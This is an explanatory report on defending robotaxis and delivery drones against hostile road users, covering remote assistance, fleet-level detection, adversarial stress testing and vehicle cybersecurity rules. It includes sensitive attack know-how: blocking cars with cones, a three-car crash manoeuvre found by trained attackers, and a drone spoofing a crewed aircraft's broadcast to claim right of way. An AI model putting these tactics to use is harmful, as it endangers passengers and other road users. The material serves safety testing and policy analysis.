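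Remote driving would give an operator more ways to rescue a passenger, but delay makes it riskier. The companies reported average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car moving at 10 miles per hour travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Remote control also gives a hacker a way to take over the vehicle, whereas a truck that treats remote messages only as advice can reject them.

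That refusal isn't completely reliable. According to Markey's office, a federal investigation found that a Waymo passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. An attacker who confuses the car may also confuse the assistant, who sees the scene through the car's cameras.

### When a passenger is in danger

Waymo's help page advises passengers whose ride is interrupted to stay in the car with their seat belts fastened, leave the controls alone and wait for support to contact them. Waymo tells passengers in immediate danger to call 911, according to Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo*. A call made through Waymo's app also alerts its support team, a spokesperson says in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*.

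Waymo's guide says its staff can call the police themselves, for example after a serious collision with injuries or when vehicles are blocking traffic. Police and rescuers can reach the company on a 24-hour number, and staff can unlock the car's doors remotely or send someone to move it. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person.

Griffith reports in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* that Waymo said it did not move the car during the January 2026 attack in San Francisco because someone was standing nearby. A spokesperson said support staff stayed on the phone throughout.

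The company responded in much the same way on 9 May, when two men smashed the windscreen of a Waymo with a passenger inside. Remote staff noticed that the car wasn't moving and called the police, but the staff refused to move the car because it was blocked, according to World Journal's *Waymo乘客凌晨遭襲受困 自駕計程車安全再受考驗*. They couldn't tell the passenger when the police would arrive.

In both cases people noticed the attack while it was happening, so a better detector would not have helped the passengers much. They needed a way out or faster help. Koopman, a critic of the companies' approach, told Gazetteer SF that human drivers are also "the captain of the ship", responsible for whatever happens on board. Remote staff could fill part of that role by staying in contact with the passengers, recording the attacker and warning him over a loudspeaker. They could also have the car leave as soon as it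 has a clear path, even if it has to abandon the planned route.

Calling the police automatically would be a mistake if there were 1,000 false alarms for every real one. It makes more sense once a car has stopped, someone has struck it and a remote assistant has looked at the pictures.

### Learning across the fleet

A company can notice patterns across its fleet that one car can't detect. Suppose an attacker tries a manoeuvre on 20 robotaxis a day, and an honest commuter also meets 20 a day. The detector from the earlier example would raise almost 20 alarms a day for the attacker and, on average, one every five days for the commuter. If the company investigates any vehicle that causes five alarms in a day, it will notice the attacker by about the fifth or sixth attempt. If the commuter's false alarms are independent, the commuter would cause five alarms on fewer than one day in 700,000.

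That would seriously limit an attacker's practice on the street, because the trained attacker in Behzadan and Munir's racing simulation needed 470 attempts even against the easier of its two victims. An attacker could still practice in a simulator or on a private copy of the software.

However, false alarms about the same vehicle aren't really independent, because a street sweeper or a habitually bad driver may look strange to every robotaxi. A flag should therefore lead to a human review, with robotaxis keeping more distance from the vehicle in the meantime rather than stopping whenever it appears. The company would also have to decide how long to keep records about people who may have done nothing wrong. The Toyota in Denver belonged to a leasing company, so the warning might have carried over to its next driver.

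Once staff confirm an attack, the company can warn other cars to avoid the street. After the prank with 50 taxis, Waymo disabled rides within two blocks. An attacker could exploit this by staging one attack to close a whole neighbourhood to robotaxis, or by sending false reports if cars accept them from outside the company. Authenticating messages and making warnings expire quickly would limit the damage.

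Changing the driving policy takes longer, because a hurried repair could put a new fault into every car at once. Having the cars avoid a place or a manoeuvre for a few days gives engineers time to test a repair properly, including against a newly trained attacker.

### Should a car be less predictable?

An attacker can prepare for a response only if he knows what it will be. Suppose a car can respond to a certain kind of cut-in by braking or by changing lanes. Both are normally safe, and the attacker can cause a crash only by correctly guessing which one the car will choose. If the car always brakes, he succeeds every time, but if it chooses at random with equal probability, he succeeds only half the time, however much he practices.

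*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) applies game theory to choosing defences for image classifiers. In the study, no defence stopped every attack, and no attack defeated every defence. One attack that was extremely effective against two defences failed 94% of the time against another. The defender therefore does best to choose among defences at random, with probabilities calculated so that no attack works well. This works only if the defences have different weaknesses.

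Cyclists, drivers and pedestrians rely on a car behaving as cars usually do, so randomising its behaviour to thwart attackers can also cause crashes. If one encounter in 100,000 is an attack that would cause a crash, and randomising prevents half of these crashes, it prevents one crash per 200,000 encounters. It does more harm than good if it causes more than one equally bad crash per 200,000 ordinary encounters. Making cars sometimes move towards pedestrians at a crossing would surely do more harm than good.

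Randomising is much easier to justify where nobody outside the company depends on the choice. A robotaxi can vary its route between two points, and a delivery drone can vary its approach to a depot, so that an attacker doesn't know where to wait. This may take a few extra minutes or use some battery. A car could also vary its following distance slightly, as long as it never goes below the safe minimum. But it should yield, signal and brake as people expect, even though an attacker can learn those patterns too.

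## How should a system be tested, and what do the rules require?

A robotaxi company can test how its cars cope with a hostile driver by training a simulated attacker against its driving software, then studying the failures and fixing what it can. Bertoin and colleagues propose using attackers trained this way when certifying drones. They argue that existing certification shows that a collision-avoidance system works properly but doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting its predictable advice.

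Tests of this kind can measure how often a vehicle fails in ordinary traffic and how badly a determined attacker can make it fail. The methods for the two are so similar that it is easy to mistake one result for the other.

### Looking for the likeliest failure

In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues describe a search that some of them first published in 2015. They used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, was still developing it. The family includes a drone version, ACAS-Xu, but they tested the version for airliners, which told pilots when to climb or descend.

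In the search, a learning agent controls the uncertain parts of a simulation, such as the wind or other pilots' manoeuvres, and tries to bring about a failure. It looks for the most probable one, because some failure is nearly always possible. An oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, for example, and a designer learns little from a crash that nobody could have avoided. The goal is

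$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $x_t$ is what the agent makes happen next, and $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is how probable that is in ordinary operation. $E$ is the set of failures, and $T$ is the last step. The agent's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

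where $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the agent earns most from a failure made up of likely events.

Suppose one collision requires a sudden cut-in (one chance in 1,000) followed by hard braking (one in 100), and another requires five exactly timed movements, each with one chance in 100. The first has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the second 1 in 10 billion, so the search ranks the first higher. An attacker would choose whichever he could carry out more reliably.

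The FAA supplied the prototype as a compiled program, so Lee and colleagues could not see its internal state. They let the agent choose only the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the agent could return to a promising moment by replaying them. A regulator could test a manufacturer's software this way without seeing the code.

The team counted a near collision whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 among three. The encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near collision, so these aren't rates for real airspace. In some of the three-aircraft cases, all the aircraft received conflicting messages from one another and then the same instruction, so none gained height over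 the others. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it.

Other failures required a pilot to do the opposite of what the system advised for several seconds, or to climb or dive suddenly towards another aircraft just before the two passed each other. Lee and colleagues consider these extremely unlikely because pilots don't normally fly that way, but a hostile pilot might. The simulated pilots always obeyed the system's advice after a short delay. To turn this search into a test against attackers, a tester would remove the third line of the reward and let the hostile aircraft ignore the advice.

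### Comparing two systems

Lee and colleagues also searched for situations in which one system fails and another doesn't. They simulated both systems with the same seeds, rewarding the agent when the first failed and penalising it when the second did.

They used this to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. They kept the ten best flights from each of 2,700 starting situations, 27,000 in all. In 28 of these, ACAS X allowed a near collision that TCAS avoided. When they swapped the two systems, they found 39 flights in which TCAS allowed a near collision that ACAS X avoided. Other studies had found that ACAS X reduced the overall risk of a near collision by 17 to 54% compared with TCAS. But ACAS X gives some warnings later to avoid needless alarms, which leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. A replacement can therefore be safer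 on average and still have a weakness that the old system lacked.

The same comparison could help decide whether a careful driver would have escaped an attack. The tester would replace the second system with a model of a careful human driver. The search would then gain little from ramming the robotaxi, because the modelled driver would be hit too, and would favour manoeuvres that only the robotaxi handles badly. The result would depend on how accurately the model represents a careful driver.

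### Using hostile traffic to save time

American drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles, according to *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). Showing that a self-driving car crashes no more often could take hundreds of millions of miles or more, and most of those miles would be uneventful.

Feng and colleagues make the traffic around the car more dangerous and then correct for having done so. The other cars drive normally most of the time. A neural network decides when one of them should make a hostile move, and with what probability. The team then estimates the crash rate in normal traffic from $n$ test runs:

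$$P(\text{crash}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

$C_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, and $x_i$ is the traffic's behaviour in that run. $P(x_i)$ is the probability of that behaviour in normal traffic, and $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test. If normal drivers make a certain cut-in once in 100,000 opportunities and the test traffic makes it once in 10, each resulting crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash.

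Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to train hostile traffic because dangerous moments were too rare. The team therefore discarded the uneventful moments, which made up 99.3% of time steps in one experiment. They call this method dense reinforcement learning.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of runs in the hostile traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic. After the correction, the crash rate estimated from hostile traffic agreed with the estimate from normal traffic. Estimating the rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 runs in hostile traffic, compared with 190 million in normal traffic. The same hostile traffic gave an accurate estimate for a second driving model without retraining.

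They then drove a real car running Autoware, the open-source self-driving system, on two test tracks. A computer added simulated cars to what the real car perceived, so collisions with them did no damage. The estimates needed 156 runs on the highway track and 117 on the urban one to reach a precision that would otherwise have taken more than 20 million runs on each.

Researchers have continued to use dense reinforcement learning. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses it to design test traffic, and *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites it as evidence that learning-based methods can actively expose a vehicle's failures.

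### A safe average and a dangerous worst case

The corrected crash rate measures only how often the car fails in ordinary traffic. Suppose a manoeuvre makes a robotaxi crash nine times out of ten, but ordinary drivers make it only once in 10 million miles. The manoeuvre would add 0.09 crashes per million miles, about 5% of the rate for American drivers.

The correction is designed to give such a fault little weight. If nobody in the recordings of normal traffic behaves like the attacker, $P(x_i)$ is close to zero and the crash adds almost nothing to the estimate. This is appropriate for measuring everyday risk, but it underestimates the danger from someone who behaves that way deliberately.

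The uncorrected rate of 0.32% is not an answer to the second question either, because the team trained the hostile traffic to make the estimate precise, not to do as much harm as possible. In a separate experiment, they did train for harm, using a network that controlled the eight cars nearest the victim and received 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. In one of the resulting crashes, three cars surrounded the victim: one cut in from the front right, a second moved over from behind on the left, and a third accelerated from behind on the right.

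Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues also distinguish safety testing, which looks for faults that may appear in normal operation, from their own work, which looks for ways an attacker can exploit the vehicle.

### What a failed attack proves

If a trained attacker makes 200 independent attempts against a robotaxi and all of them fail, the tester can be 95% confident that this attacker succeeds less than about 1.5% of the time under the same conditions. That bound does not apply to other attackers. The developer of the Go program KataGo trained it to withstand known attackers, but new ones still beat it.

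When a trained attacker succeeds, the harm it does is a lower bound on the system's exploitability, since the worst possible attacker would do at least as much. Testing with attacks cannot show the most harm an attacker could do, however many of them fail.

Lee and colleagues' search found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, and they also couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. A drone tester who tried only the slowest of Bertoin and colleagues' three attackers would have passed ACAS-Xu, although the fastest nearly always succeeded.

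If a search for weaknesses finds none, a tester can plant a known weakness in a copy of the system and check whether the search finds it. If it doesn't, its failure to find one in the real system is very little evidence of security. The tester can also give the attacker advantages that a criminal would lack, such as exact positions and unlimited practice. If the attacker still fails, that is stronger evidence of security than a failure without those advantages. However, only a proof could set an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve, and a hostile driver may break the proof's assumptions.

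### A checklist for testers

These limits suggest five things to ask of any test against hostile agents:

1. State the threat model. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues' attacker controls one car, can use any throttle, braking or steering at any moment, and can't reverse. A reader can see at once that the test doesn't cover two cars working together or a person on foot.
2. Train fresh attackers against the final system. The system should include its emergency braking and any safety filter.
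3. Report the attackers' budget. This means the training time, computing power and access to the victim, and how many attackers failed as well as how many succeeded. If the success rate was still rising when training ended, the tester probably stopped too early.
4. Measure stopping and diversion as well as crashes. For a blockade, the tester should record how long the vehicle stood still and whether it missed a safe chance to leave. For a diversion, the distance from the intended destination matters most.
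5. Retest after every update. Replaying old attacks is cheap and shows whether a repaired fault has returned. A search for failures that the new version has and the old one lacked can then look for new weaknesses, along with freshly trained attackers.

A company could publish the threat model, the budget and the failure rates without publishing the manoeuvres. Outsiders could then judge how hard it had looked for failures, and criminals would learn much less.

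### International rules on vehicle cybersecurity

None of the main rules on road vehicles requires a manufacturer to train an attacker against its driving policy. The rules differ in how far their wording could cover a hostile road user who doesn't tamper with anything.

UN Regulation 155 is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, and manufacturers must meet it to sell new cars in the EU and Japan. Before approval, they must assess the risks to each type of vehicle and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of their security measures. The official text on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's legal database, defines a threat as "a potential cause of an unwanted incident" that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. It defines a vulnerability as "a weakness of an asset or mitigation" that a threat can exploit.

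The regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", which most naturally excludes someone who only drives badly nearby. Under its definitions of threat and vulnerability alone, a driver who cuts in and brakes could be a threat, and a car that follows too closely could have a vulnerability. The regulation does cover false signals as well as break-ins. A 2024 supplement improved its "explanations and examples for spoofing threats", according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations.

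Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under the regulation, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval body. Manufacturers must identify risks from their suppliers and pass security requirements on to those suppliers. A company that supplies driving software for another firm's cars would therefore have to meet that firm's security requirements rather than apply for approval itself.

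ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard from 2021, gives engineers a way to meet such requirements. VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from a company that sells vehicle security products, advises manufacturers to build their security management on the standard and to analyse the threats to each vehicle type. The standard covers "electrical and electronic (E/E) systems in road vehicles", so, like the UN regulation, it is mainly about tampering.

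Its method would suit hostile driving well, though. One of its options is to rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment the attacker needs. Stopping a robotaxi with a traffic cone would rate as very easy on nearly every count, while an attack by a trained hostile driver would rate as much harder. A manufacturer could voluntarily include both attacks in its analysis.

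### The EU's AI Act

The wording of Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act fits a hostile road user much better. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change the systems' behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. The attacks it lists include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". If an attacker chooses a manoeuvre because a driving policy misreads it, that manoeuvre could reasonably count as such an input, even though it reaches the policy through the car's own cameras.

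The article also requires systems to be resilient to errors and faults that arise "due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". This requirement could cover careless drivers as well as hostile ones.

But Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars or drones, because the Act leaves products covered by the EU's vehicle and aviation laws almost entirely to those laws. It amends those laws so that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission writes new technical rules under them. Whether a robotaxi must withstand hostile driving in the EU will therefore depend on what the Commission writes. A rule that copied only the cybersecurity language of the UN regulation would not require it.

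### British and American rules on self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for driving rather than for electronics. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". As of 2025, the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

This standard could cover hostile behaviour without mentioning it. A self-driving car falls short if it doesn't avoid a crash that a careful human would have avoided, even if a hostile driver provoked the crash on purpose. The car isn't at fault if no human could have escaped. But to catch faults that only an attacker would trigger, the safety principles would have to require worst-case tests as well as a good accident record.

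In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. As of 2025, these standards covered equipment such as brakes and lights and included no test of how driving software responds to other road users. States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads.

Federal recall law covers defects that create an "unreasonable risk of accidents". In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet, so recalls already cover hacking. They could presumably also cover a manoeuvre that reliably makes a robotaxi crash, since the law applies to the risk however an attacker creates it. A weakness that lets someone block a car without hurting anyone fits the wording less well.

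Blockades may also go unrecorded. An order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and amended in 2025 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Surrounding a robotaxi with cones and pelting it with eggs isn't a crash, so the regulator can't count such attacks from these reports.

### The American rule for delivery drones

The FAA hasn't finalized Part 108, the rule that would matter most for American delivery drones. Most commercial drones still need an individual waiver to fly beyond their operator's sight, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The FAA proposed Part 108 in August 2025 as a general framework for such flights. It later reopened public comment on right of way and on electronic conspicuity (devices that broadcast an aircraft's position), according to the agency's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond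 Visual Line of Sight Operations*.

The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 without making its contents public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The review was still going on as of 3 December, four days before the deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

The proposal described in FAA's *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)* (2025) covers both security and keeping drones away from other aircraft. Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025), a law firm's analysis, describes the cybersecurity duties the proposal would place on the drone industry. Those duties are a natural way to address hacking. An attacker who only flies close to a delivery drone comes under the separation rules instead, and these may make the attack easier because it relies on the drone keeping its distance.

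The right-of-way rule could affect how easily someone can force a drone off its route. Under the 2025 proposal, drones would have to yield to aircraft that broadcast their position, while crewed aircraft that didn't broadcast would in many places have to yield to drones. A hostile drone could therefore claim priority over a delivery drone by broadcasting like a crewed aircraft, although this would also give investigators a signal to follow.
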